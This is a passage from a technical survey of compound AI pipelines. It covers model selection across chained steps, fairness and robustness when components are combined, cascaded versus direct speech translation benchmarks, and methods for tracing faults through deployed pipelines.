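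| | Translator X | Translator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | 95 × 0.96 = 91.2 | 95 × 0.94 = 89.3 |
| Recogniser B | 90 × 0.96 = 86.4 | 90 × 0.94 + 8 = 92.6 |

Picking the more accurate model for each step gives A and X, but the best chain combines B and Y. An engineer who starts with A and X and changes one model at a time won't find it, because either change alone makes the chain worse.

Improving an early model can make a later one worse, even after the later one is retrained. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this a "self-defeating improvement" in *Fixes That Fail*. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way, which leaves a later model with less information for identifying the breed. Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

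### When the best parts make the best whole

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions under which choosing the best model for each step does work. Improving a step must never make the final result worse. The ranking of models for a step must be the same whichever models do the other steps. A better model at one step must never harm another step. Under these conditions, replacing any model with the best one for its step can't make the chain worse, so a chain built from the best model for each step is at least as good as any other. The invented example breaks the second condition, because X is the better translator after A, but Y is better after B.

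When the conditions hold, evaluators can rate each model at each step instead of rating every combination. With ten models and six steps, that means rating 60 pairs of a model and a step rather than a million combinations.

The clearest example is an artificial puzzle that Chen and colleagues gave to models from 2024. The first step is to find a task in a long table, and the second is to solve it. A typical task is "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1, so the answer is 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right task every time but treated 10.9 as less than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the sums right but often picked the wrong task. The best single model solved 30% of the puzzles, while using Claude for the first step and Gemini for the second solved all of them. On four established benchmarks, mixing models scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best single model.

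The same puzzle also shows a weakness of judging a chain only by its final answers. A search that changed one model at a time got stuck with GPT-4o mini doing both steps. Switching to a model that found the right task more often didn't raise the score, because the solver still got the sums wrong. When a language model graded each step separately, its grades showed that Claude was the better finder, and the search could continue.

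Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions don't always hold. In *SCOPE*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think such conditions rarely hold. Their method looks for the cheapest combination of models that scores at most 1% below a chain that uses GPT-5.2 for every step. On new data from three tasks, the combinations it found cost 2% to 5% as much as the GPT-5.2 chain and scored higher. The largest gain was in filling in missing data, where the score rose from 0.74 to 0.88. So the most expensive model is a poor default, but the results are weaker evidence that the steps affect each other, because a cheaper model may be better at some of them.

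Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, found a clearer interaction. They tried all 81 pairings of nine models on questions that require combining several facts. One model acted as planner and could pass the question to the other, the solver, which had search tools. Accuracy was 31.71% with Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles, but 74.27% with Ministral 3 8B, a much smaller model, as planner and Opus as solver. Opus often answered from memory instead of calling the solver, and all nine pairings with Opus as planner were among the worst eleven. The gap is partly due to the pipeline's design, since a rule that forced the planner to call the solver might remove much of it.

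On maths questions, by contrast, the best pairing had Opus answer and a smaller Claude model check the answer. With Opus answering, the choice of checker changed accuracy by less than 3 points. Interactions between steps can therefore be very large or almost absent, and it is hard to predict which from model descriptions. When Hua and colleagues had a language model propose combinations from descriptions, the method failed badly on the questions that needed several facts. Testing is more reliable, but running every pairing cost $51.90 for those questions and $123.87 for the maths. A search that ran a fifth of the tests came within a point of the best accuracy on both.

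Choosing the models with the best individual results is also unreliable when models work as a team on the same question. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, chose teams of four from pools of 10 and 32 models and combined their work in four ways. No selection method was best in every case. Judging from the published scores, the top four individual models beat the average random team in only 13 of 24 comparisons. The largest gap came on a question-answering test in which models from the larger pool took turns criticising and revising a shared draft. The top four scored 24.8%, while four models chosen first for ability and then for varied descriptions scored 65.0%. But merging the top four from the larger pool into a single model gave 85.1% on maths problems, close to the best result of 87.3%.

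### Fair and robust parts

A system can also lose fairness when its parts are combined. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call a decision fair if similar people have similar chances. Formally, for any two people u and v,

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v),

where p is a person's chance of a positive decision and D measures how much the two people differ in ways relevant to that decision.

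Two advertisers can each be fair by their own standards and still give equally qualified people very different chances of seeing a job advert. Suppose a job advertiser and a seller of household goods compete for one space on a web page. The job advertiser bids 80% of the time for each of two equally qualified people. The seller bids 50% of the time for one of them, a new parent, and 10% of the time for the other, which is fair if the parent is that much more likely to buy. If the seller wins whenever both bid, the parent sees the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the other person with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

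The numbers here are invented, but Dwork and Ilvento prove that the problem is general. For any two tasks on which people differ, and any rule for settling which task wins, there are ways of deciding each task that are fair separately but unfair when the tasks compete. They avoid this by picking one advertiser at random before anyone bids and letting only that one decide. If each advertiser is picked half the time, both people see the job advert with probability 0.40, though the page shows fewer adverts overall.

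A system of fair parts can also be unfair when people get several chances. Suppose fairness allows two applicants' chances of admission to differ by at most 0.10, and two colleges each independently admit one applicant with probability 0.20 and the other with probability 0.10. Their chances of getting into at least one college are 0.36 and 0.19, a gap of 0.17. Dwork and Ilvento show that parts that seem unfair can also make a fair system, so testing the parts separately can make a system look either more or less fair than it is.

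These examples combine decisions side by side. When decisions are chained, the effect on fairness can be better or worse, depending on what passes between the stages. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) gives conditions under which the fairness of a chain is the product of a fairness factor for each stage, much like the product rule. But *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that when later decisions depend on who is left, even two stages can produce any degree of unfairness. For example, if a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer, each person's chance of promotion depends on who else was hired.

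Robustness has a similar problem. A classifier is robust on a picture if changing the picture by up to a small, fixed amount never alters its answer. Some classifiers come with a certifier, a program that can prove this for a particular picture. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied cascades, which try several classifiers in order and use the first certified answer. Unlike the models in a chain, all the classifiers in a cascade receive the same picture.

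Mangal and colleagues prove with a counterexample that a cascade's certificate can be false even when all its classifiers' certificates are valid. Suppose the first classifier can't certify its answer for a picture, so the cascade uses the second one's certified answer, "cat". If the first classifier certifies "dog" for a slightly changed version of the picture, the cascade stops there and its answer changes, even though both classifiers' certificates are still valid.

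A cascade for handwritten digits gave correct, certified answers for 96.33% of the test images, but only 11.17% of its answers were correct and survived an attack based on this weakness. The best single classifier gave correct answers with valid certificates for 95.54%. Cascades for colour photographs held up better. In all seven tests, more of their correct answers survived the attack than the best single classifier could certify, though a stronger attack might change more of them.

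### One score for fairness and cost

Lakkaraju, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *Rating Composite AI Models for Robustness Through Probabilistic Planning*, cite both of these problems as reasons to choose a chain's models together. They treat each choice of model as an action with a random result, because the score depends on which batch of data the planner happens to draw. The reward for an action is

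R = η₁ × ATE − η₂ × WRS − η₃ × DIE − η₄ × cost,

where the weights η₁ to η₄ set how much each term counts. For a model that rates the sentiment of messages, the terms mean the following:

- **ATE**, the average treatment effect, measures how much the output changes when something that should matter changes, such as a message being angry instead of happy.
- **WRS**, the weighted rejection score, measures differences between groups, such as men and women. It adds 1.0 if the groups' average outputs differ at the 95% confidence level, 0.8 if they differ at 70%, and 0.6 if they differ at 60%. The last test is very loose, since two groups with the same true average would fail it in 40% of samples.
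- **DIE**, the deconfounding impact estimate, measures how far gender distorts the estimate of ATE. If most of the angry messages come from men, a model that reacts to men's names can look as if it reacts to anger. DIE is the difference between ATE before and after adjusting for gender.
- **Cost** is a fixed charge for using a model. In the smaller sentiment task, it is 0.5 for a translation and 0.1 for a sentiment model.

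The planner learns by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table that estimates, for each stage and each available model, the total reward from that point to the end of the chain. After each choice, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ × (the best estimate for the next stage),

where r is the reward just received and γ sets how much later rewards count. A first step that causes trouble later therefore loses value in the table. The step-by-step rule that Lakkaraju and colleagues used for comparison has no such memory. At each stage, it picks the model with the lowest combination of cost and WRS on the current batch.

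### The learned planner against the step-by-step rule

In the two sentiment tasks, the first stage either leaves the message alone or translates it into Spanish or Danish and back, which earlier research found can reduce bias. The second stage uses one of five sentiment models, including a random one and a deliberately biased one. The smaller task has 1,517 helpdesk messages, with "Hey boy", "Hey girl" or "Hey" added to signal gender. The larger one has 3,543 messages from 18 people learning to solve a Rubik's Cube. Gender may be a confounder in the larger task, so its reward includes DIE.

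The synthetic chains have 10 stages with 5 models each, or 30 stages with 15 models each. One family of models favours one group, and the other hardly does. Switching between the families adds a penalty of 0.5.

The table shows the average rewards, where closer to zero is better. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained up to three versions of the planner per task, with different penalties, and the table gives the best one:

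| Task | Learned planner | Step-by-step rule | Same fair model throughout | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sentiment task | −0.36 | −0.25 | – | −2.30 |
| Larger sentiment task | −0.50 | −2.24 | – | −3.50 |
| Synthetic, 10 stages | −10.93 | −10.45 | −11.04 | −14.09 |
| Synthetic, 30 stages | −11.06 | −10.14 | −11.37 | −13.85 |

The learned planner did clearly better than the step-by-step rule on the larger sentiment task, but slightly worse on the other three. Its advantage on the sentiment task may not come from looking ahead. In 93% of cases, the planner skipped translation and used TextBlob, a sentiment model based on word lists. The step-by-step rule seems to have skipped translation too, since its average cost was 0.10, the cost of a sentiment model alone. If so, the two methods must have differed in their choice of sentiment model, although TextBlob was available to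 both. Perhaps noise in single batches misled the rule, while the planner's table averaged over many batches.

The size of the planner's lead is also uncertain. The stated weight for WRS is 1, but the rewards match the published averages only if the weight is about 10. With a weight of 1, the lead on the larger task would shrink from 1.74 to about 0.5.

The synthetic chains required little planning. Each stage passes on the average output of all its models, whichever one the planner picked, so a bad choice doesn't harm the next stage's input. Only the switching penalty links the choices, and both methods incurred about the same penalty as a policy that never switches, so neither gained an advantage there. Using the same fair model at every stage did almost as well as the learned planner, and on the 10-stage chain it beat one of the planner's three versions.

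The learned planner took about 0.14 milliseconds per decision on the 30-stage chain, compared with 16.57 for the step-by-step rule. These times exclude running the models, whose outputs the researchers had generated in advance. A real translation would probably take far longer than either decision.

The reward also leaves out accuracy. In both sentiment tasks, η₁ was 0, so the planner got no credit for choosing a model that responds to a message's content. A model that gave every message the same score would show no group differences or confounding, so it would get the highest reward possible at its price. A helpdesk that wanted to find its angry customers would need to test accuracy separately.

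## Speech translation: two chained models against one

Researchers call the first two steps of the dubbing chain, speech recognition followed by translation, a cascade. A direct model translates English speech into French text without writing a transcript. Researchers have compared the two designs for years, so speech translation is a good test of whether a hand-off between models reduces accuracy. The product rule suggests that it should, because a second model adds a second chance to fail.

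### What a transcript loses

Suppose a doctor says "She can't take penicillin" and the speech recogniser writes "She can take penicillin". A good translation model will turn this into fluent French that means the opposite of what the doctor said. The transcript is grammatical, so it contains no sign of the error.

A transcript can lose meaning even when every word is correct. If a customer says "We ordered the *red* chairs", the stress implies that chairs of another colour arrived. French often expresses this kind of contrast through word order ("Ce sont les chaises rouges qu'on a commandées"), but a transcript of the words alone doesn't show that the contrast is needed. A better recogniser could fix the penicillin sentence, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

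*Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) identifies this commitment to a transcript as one of two main weaknesses of cascades. The other is that developers train the two models separately, for different goals. The usual score for a recogniser counts wrong words, so writing "can" for "can't" counts the same as writing "a" for "the", though only the first mistake could harm the patient.

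Passing text from one model to another can also split it in the wrong place. In *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022), the cascade translated captions block by block, so a badly placed boundary could separate a phrase from the words needed to translate it. A direct model trained on the same data did better for every language pair, by an average of 3.9 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

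Another example comes from the hand-off to the speech synthesiser. *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) describes a chain that turned the spoken name "Mogadischu", German for Mogadishu, into the text "UgoDIShu". The synthesiser treated this as four words and read the D and the I as separate letters, which made the speech impossible to understand. A direct speech-to-speech model mostly copied the sound of the name, and people could understand it. Even so, the direct models in those experiments didn't translate better than the chains overall.

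### Why cascades lasted

Cascades have more data to learn from, because recordings with transcripts and texts with translations are both easier to find than recordings with translations. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared a cascade with a direct model built from similar parts. The direct model did better when both had all the training data, but not when they had only some of it.

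An engineer can also replace one half of a cascade without touching the other. A person who speaks English but no French can read the transcript, notice that the doctor actually said "can't", and correct the transcript once before three translators use it. Checking a direct model's output requires someone who knows both languages.

But a cascade needs a written source language, and *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) points out that many endangered languages have no written form. In *Listen and Translate* (2016), Bérard and Pietquin built an early direct model that used no transcripts. They suggested that bilingual speakers could create training data by reading a text in one language and saying it aloud in the other. By 2020, many direct models still hadn't solved the cascade's problems. Sperber and Paulik attribute this to compromises developers made because data was scarce.

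Results since then have varied with the task. In 2023, according to *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation*, cascades were still best when the system had the whole recording before it began translating, while the two designs were competitive for live translation. *Towards Building Large Scale Datasets and State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Translation Systems* (2024) found little difference between the two designs for translation from English into most of the Indian languages it tested.

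The main yearly competition, the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT), drew 32 teams in 2025, according to *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025). Cascades generally beat direct models in the 2024 and 2025 rounds. They also persist in live translation, where the delay added by a second model matters most. The references in *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) include at least two 2026 entries on live translation with "cascaded" in their titles.

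### Twenty-two systems compared

Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They joined four speech models to three language models to make 12 cascades, with no further training. They also tested the four speech models as direct translators, along with six language models that accept speech as input. The tests covered 13 language pairs, all to or from English. The main measure was a strict version of xCOMET, a program that estimates translation quality on a scale up to 100. This version also penalises output in the wrong language.

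Papi and colleagues conclude that cascades are the most reliable design overall. But the direct models they tested include several weak ones, so an average over each group says as much about the models as about the design. A better comparison is between Qwen3-Omni, a direct model, and cascades that translate with Qwen3, the language model it is built on. Each score is an average over several languages:

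| System | Read sentences, into English | Short recordings, from English | Parliament speeches, into English | YouTube clips, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni (direct) | 93.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 66.3 |
| Whisper + Qwen3 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 65.0 |
| Seamless + Qwen3 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 87.1 | 35.8 |
| Canary + Qwen3 | – | 85.8 | 87.9 | 64.8 |
| OWSM + Qwen3 | 89.4 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 52.8 |

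Qwen3-Omni beat the Whisper cascade on all seven averages, including three that the table leaves out, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Compared with the best cascade on each test, it won five of the seven, by at most 1.4 points. Even that small lead may come from a better speech encoder, the part that processes sound, rather than from avoiding a transcript. Qwen3-Omni has its own encoder, which its developers trained on 20 million hours of audio.

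The choice of recogniser mattered far more. Switching from Whisper to Seamless lowered the cascade's score by 29 points on the YouTube clips but raised it by 4 points on the short recordings.

Whisper can also translate into English by itself, which allows a comparison using the same speech model. Adding Aya, a language model, as a separate translator raised Whisper's score from 84.8 to 92.6 on read sentences, from 73.3 to 82.5 on short recordings and from 79.2 to 86.3 on Parliament speeches. Aya's better translation more than made up for any loss from the hand-off between models. This doesn't contradict the product rule, which is about how a chain performs relative to its own steps, not relative to a single model that does the whole job less well.

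### Noise, accents, names and long talks

Voxtral, another direct model, uses Whisper's speech encoder but passes the encoded sound to its language model without first turning it into text. Comparing it with the cascade of Whisper and Aya therefore holds much of the hearing constant, although the language models differ:

| Test | Whisper + Aya (cascade) | Voxtral (direct) |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament speeches, into English | 86.3 | 86.3 |
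| YouTube clips, from English | 66.2 | 65.2 |
| Accented speech, from English | 86.6 | 87.8 |
| Conversations mixing Chinese and English | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| Read sentences mixing languages | 90.2 | 91.9 |
| Score lost on Mandarin dialects | 38.9% | 17.8% |

The only large difference is on Mandarin dialects. The last row shows how much worse each system did on them than on standard Mandarin. A small loss can also mean that a system is bad at both. OWSM translating by itself lost only 1.8%, but it had the lowest scores on most of the ordinary tests. Voxtral did well on the ordinary tests, so its advantage on dialects is more convincing.

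Direct models also had an advantage in noise. With other people talking in the background, every system lost at least 38% of its score, and the cascade of Whisper and Aya lost just over half. Papi and colleagues examined the outputs and found that recognisers in noisy conditions often produced words that nobody had said. The language models had no access to the recording, so they translated the invented words and sometimes made the errors worse.

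Names are hard to recover from context. Qwen3-Omni reproduced 74.5% of them exactly, compared with 65.1% for the chain of Whisper and Aya. The gap was much smaller for technical terms, where Qwen3-Omni led by 80.9% to 79.2%.

Most cascades handled whole talks better than some direct models did. Two direct models, DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio, scored more than 90% lower on whole talks than on single sentences. Cascades with Canary or OWSM scored almost as well on whole talks as on single sentences. Voxtral, a direct model, did too, so length isn't a problem for every direct model.

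Cascades also did better than most direct models on emotional speech. On acted conversations in Chinese, Whisper chained with Aya scored 78.1 on xCOMET, and Qwen2-Audio scored 70.0. xCOMET compares only texts, so a translation that misses a speaker's sarcasm may still score well, and these scores don't show that tone survives in a transcript. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well systems convey what a speaker means to do with their words. The best system scored 1.2 points below people on a five-point scale.

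### What human judges preferred

Five native speakers rated translations from three of the systems in *Hearing to Translate*, with 60 items for each of eight language pairs. The cascade of Canary and Aya averaged 81.7 out of 100, Voxtral averaged 80.4, and Seamless, used as a direct translator, averaged 78.3. The cascade scored highest in all three pairs into English, and from English into German and Chinese. Voxtral scored highest from English into Italian and Dutch, and Seamless from English into Spanish.

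Most of Seamless's deficit came from Chinese, where it scored 54.9 and the cascade scored 76.0. Without that language pair, the averages are 82.4 for the cascade, 81.6 for Seamless and 81.5 for Voxtral. With so few items, those differences are too small to rank the designs. The judges also did not rate Qwen3-Omni, the strongest direct model on the automatic tests.

xCOMET's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.46 across all the translations, but at only 0.15 for ranking the three translations of the same sentence. Its average over thousands of sentences is therefore more reliable than its choice between two translations of one clip.

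Using one model isn't necessarily faster, either. Qwen3-Omni, a single model, and the cascades with Aya were the slowest systems that Papi and colleagues timed, while Voxtral, also a single model, was up to 33 times faster. All of these are downloadable models from 2025 or earlier, and most are much smaller than the strongest commercial models, so the rankings may already have changed.

### Passing on more than one guess

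A recogniser often has more than one plausible transcript. It might give "She can take penicillin" a probability of 55% and "She can't take penicillin" 45%, but an ordinary cascade passes on only the first. If the cascade passed on both with their probabilities, the translator could use an earlier sentence, such as "She's allergic to antibiotics", to choose the second. An assistant could also ask the user when the probabilities are this close.

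*Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026), from a team at KIT, a German university, suggests how much the discarded guesses could improve accuracy. Its model's default transcripts had an error rate of 40.77%. Always picking the best of several candidates, which requires knowing the right answer, would have lowered this by 32.10 points. Picking the candidate that the model considered most likely lowered it by 24.93 points, more than three quarters of the possible gain. These figures are for transcripts, not translations, and the high initial error rate left unusual room for improvement. The same rule made answers to questions about the recordings 9.21 points worse, so choosing by the model's confidence doesn't improve every kind of output.

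Another remedy is to train the translator on the kind of mistakes it will receive. In *Cascaded Models With Cyclic Feedback For Direct Speech Translation*, Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2020) trained a translator on several imperfect transcripts of each recording so that it learned to tolerate different spellings. They also used the quality of the translations to decide what the recogniser should learn next. On two German-to-English tests, the cascade beat a direct model built from the same kinds of components and trained on the same data by up to 3.8 and 5.1 BLEU points. Because the comparison is with a direct model and includes both changes, it doesn't show how much training on imperfect transcripts alone would improve an ordinary cascade.

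A system can also pass on the sound with the text. DeSTA2 gives its language model Whisper's transcript and a representation of the speech. Its performance dropped about half as much as Qwen2-Audio's on stuttered speech, but it was weak on ordinary sentences. Its developers trained it on only 155 hours of audio and used a small version of Whisper, so it isn't a strong test of whether passing on the sound helps.

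In the *Bel Esprit* dubbing pipeline, the synthesiser also receives the original audio, which might preserve some of the speaker's mood. That wouldn't be enough for the red chairs example, because the synthesiser would still need information about which French word to stress, and the translator would already have set the word order.

### From speech translation to automatic planning

The shortest pipeline isn't always the best. A planner that minimised steps would use Whisper alone to translate speech into English, and on these tests that was much worse than adding Aya. A planner also has to choose the right recogniser for the recording, and checking data types can't help with that.

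Competition entries are a poor guide to how well an automatically built cascade would work, because specialists choose the models, decide where to cut the audio and can train the translator on the recogniser's mistakes. An assistant that builds a new chain for each request has no time for such training. The cascades in *Hearing to Translate* are closer to what it would build, because they combine existing models with default settings. But researchers still chose strong models and widely supported languages, and a planner that relies on download counts may not.

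Other chains may also lose more information at the hand-off. A good transcript keeps nearly all the words, which carry most of what a translator needs. But if a chain describes a photograph in one sentence and then answers questions from that sentence, the second model receives little of what was in the picture. A user who asks how many people are in the background can't get a reliable answer from "a wedding in a garden", however good the second model is.

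## SETA and QUIVER: tracing a fault through a working pipeline

If a dubbed clip contains the wrong number, a French speaker may notice but can't tell whether the recogniser or the translator caused the error. An engineer can find out by reading the transcript, but nobody can read every intermediate output of a pipeline that handles thousands of requests a day, and most of those outputs have no reference answer to check against.

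Testing each model separately can also miss faults, because a model may do well on clean test data and badly on an earlier model's output. Two methods from 2026, SETA and QUIVER, compare several runs of the whole pipeline and record how each component's output changes.

### Testing without the right answers

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) tests pipelines of image models with metamorphic relations, which are rules for how an output should change, or stay the same, when someone alters the input in a known way. For example, adding faint traffic noise to a speech clip shouldn't change its transcript. An engineer can check this by comparing the transcripts made with and without the noise, even if no correct transcript is available.

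Another example runs an object detector on a photograph before and after a program adds artificial fog. The detector may miss some objects in the foggy version, but it breaks the relation if it finds any that it didn't find in the clear one.

Such relations test only consistency, so wrong outputs can pass. A recogniser passes if it writes "fifty" for "fifteen" both with and without the noise. A detector that misses every railway signal in the fog also passes, because an empty list contains no new objects.

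### How SETA assigns blame

SETA runs the pipeline on an original picture and an altered one. A component scores 1 if all its relations hold and 0 if any of them fails. The system's score is the product of the components' scores, so a single 0 makes the whole run a failure. Two formulas then divide the blame:

failure contribution = failed runs in which the component broke a relation ÷ all failed runs

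attribution score = the component's failure contribution ÷ the sum of all components' failure contributions

Suppose that in 100 failed runs the detector broke a relation 80 times, a classifier for speed signs 40 times and a classifier for signals 20 times. Their contributions are 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total, 1.40, gives attribution scores of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that these scores measure correlation, not cause. If the detector cuts out the wrong part of the picture, the classifier may fail only because of that mistake and still be assigned part of the blame. The published procedure also adds a fault to any component that ran on only one of the two pictures. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector and something else in the run fails, the procedure adds a fault to the speed-sign classifier for a picture it never received.

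A more direct test is to correct one step and see whether the final result becomes right. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 2,000 agent runs, each with a known decisive error, built by correcting failed runs and adding faults to successful ones. But correcting steps requires a source of correct steps, which SETA does not need.

### What SETA found

The main test used a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. It has one object detector and five classifiers that add details, such as the limit on a speed sign. Chowdhury and D'Souza took pictures from a public collection of railway scenes and altered them with artificial weather, blur and noise. Only two of the five classifiers ran during the test. The table shows the published attribution scores for five of the ten reported alterations:

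| Component | Fog | Brightness | Motion blur | Snow | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Main-signal classifier | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.013 |

The detector had the highest score for all ten alterations. The scores for each alteration should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.85 for fog and 0.10 for impulse noise. Perhaps they are failure contributions that nobody divided by their sum. If so, the detector's share of the blame in fog is 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or 53%.

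The detector's lead also depends on how strict its relations are, since it has to meet several conditions while a classifier only has to keep the same label. One condition is that the box around an object must overlap the original box by more than 90%, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box 100 pixels wide that shifts sideways by 6 pixels fails, since 94 ÷ 106 is 0.89, even though the classifier could probably still read the sign.

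To check SETA, Chowdhury and D'Souza used it to estimate the accuracy of three classifiers that sort small images. The estimates were 84.9%, 81.7% and 81.3%, and the true figures were 83.1%, 79.8% and 80.0%. Every estimate was within two points, but SETA ranked the two weakest classifiers in the wrong order. Their true accuracies differ by only 0.16 points, so the mistake would make little difference.

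SETA also works on text. In a test of software that reads text in photographs, an output counted as consistent if it changed by at most two characters. For the seven pictures with published results, an average of 61% of the altered versions met this standard. The results don't compare components, so they don't test how SETA divides blame among them.

### How QUIVER measures a change

*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) studies pipelines of language-model calls at ServiceNow, a business software company. Two answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing, so QUIVER measures how far apart two outputs are, using a different method for each type of output. Two different categories have a distance of 1. Two lists of 20 documents that share 15 have a distance of 0.4, because 10 of the 25 distinct documents appear in only one list. For texts, a small model estimates the difference in meaning.

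The sensitivity of a connection is the average of

change in the later output ÷ change in the earlier output.

If a search query changes by 0.2 and the list of documents it finds changes by 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. A connection amplifies changes if its average ratio is above 1 and reduces them if it is below 1.

A second quantity, occurrence-lift, measures how much more often the later output changes when the earlier one has changed than when it hasn't. The third is the bifurcation threshold, the smallest change in a component's output that makes the run take a different branch.

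### Where changes grew and where they shrank

Nilayam and Nayak call the two company pipelines System P and System Q. In System P, a rewriter rephrases the user's request, a discovery step finds documents, a planner decides what to do next, and a composer writes the answer. The public pipeline is a plain chain that answers questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It writes a query, searches, writes a second query, searches again and answers. The table shows some of the connections:

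| Pipeline | Connection | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | rewriter → discovery | 1.13 | 0.65 |
| System P | discovery → planner | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| System P | planner → composer | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| System Q | fast planner → reranker | 9.02 | not reported |
| System Q | reranker → generator | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Public chain | first query → first search | 1.37 | 0.86 |
| Public chain | first query → second query | 3.23 | 1.18 |
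| Public chain | second search → answer | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The researchers ran 500 requests on System P three times each, with settings meant to make the outputs repeatable, but at least one output differed in 92.4% of the pairs of runs. Judging by the medians, most changes shrank, even at the two connections that amplified changes on average. A minority grew, some about sevenfold, so an average near 1 can hide a few large disturbances.

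Sensitivities multiply along a path, as success rates do in the product rule, except that sensitivities can exceed 1. The product from the rewriter through discovery and the planner to the composer is 1.128 × 0.295 × 1.069 = 0.356, and the measured value was 0.366. A reworded query almost always changed the list of documents (an occurrence-lift of 0.994) but had a much smaller effect on the final answer.

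System Q has two planners that work in parallel, a search step, a reranker that reorders the search results, and a generator that writes the answer. The reranker's output varied more than any other component's, but most of that variation did not carry through to the generator's answers. This suggested that the reranker added instability without much benefit, so the team tried removing it. Nilayam and Nayak report that answers became better and more consistent, with one fewer model call per request, but they give no figures for quality.

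The ninefold ratio itself is weaker evidence, because QUIVER doesn't subtract changes that would have happened anyway. In the public chain, the second query changed by 0.312 on average, but by 0.280 even when the first query stayed the same. Most of the change therefore didn't come from the first query, and dividing it by small changes in that query produces a large ratio. But the first search changed only when the query did, so its ratio of 1.37 reflects a real dependence.

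System Q's reranker may have the same problem as the second query. Its output changed by 0.538 on average between runs of the same request, but nobody has reported how much of that change occurred when the reranker's inputs were identical.

At the end of the public chain, the passages from the second search changed by 0.345 on average and the answer by only 0.116, so different passages often led to a similar answer. This doesn't show that the composer corrects errors. A composer that always wrote the same wrong answer would also show little change, even when its documents were corrected.

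### When a small change switches the branch

System P's pipeline took a different branch in 12.9% of repeated runs. When Nilayam and Nayak changed the rewriter's prompt, the share rose to 37.5%. They attribute the increase to the new prompt, but they tested it on 115 requests chosen for being close to switching branches. The effect on ordinary requests is probably smaller.

The paper puts the rewriter's threshold at about 0.25. Most of the changes tested were around 0.7, with few below 0.4, so the true threshold could be lower. The paper also describes a switch at about 0.225. In that case, the list of documents changed by 0.367 and the planner's output by only about 0.01, but that difference included a category that decides the route. An engineer who looked only at the size of the change in the planner's output would have ignored it.

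Changing a message-type label switched the branch almost as often, in 36.5% of cases, but in a different way. It changed the planner's output by about 0.27 and the composer's by about 0.53. Steadier search results might therefore prevent some of the switches that begin with the rewriter, but wouldn't prevent those caused by the label. The public chain has no branches to switch between.

### A module's own errors and inherited ones

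A statistical model can also estimate which errors came from earlier modules using only the times at which errors occur. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, distinguish primary errors, which begin in a module, from propagated errors, which a faulty input triggers. In their formula, a module's error rate at any moment is its own constant rate plus a contribution from every past error in the stage before it. Each contribution starts at a fixed size and fades exponentially. For example, a contribution that starts at 0.3 errors per second and shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.3) each second falls to about 0.07 after five seconds. The researchers put errors into the object detection of a simulated self-driving car and predicted how often the car would fail to locate objects over the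 next 20 seconds. Their model was about as accurate as older ones when the errors were continuous, but clearly better when they came and went. The older models did not use information about errors in the earlier stage, so they had little chance of predicting sudden changes.

### What failed in 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied failures outside the laboratory. They sorted 150 incident reports into 23 kinds of failure and five groups, according to where each failure began:

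| Group | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | an outdated search index |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | invented facts when the retrieved text is poor |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | one slow service holds up the rest |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | data changes type between components |

In one retrieval failure, a company rebuilt its search index with a new model but kept the old model for encoding users' queries. The search still returned documents, but most were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody noticed for nine days. Of all the incidents, 51% were silent in this way. People took 4.2 days on average to detect a silent failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

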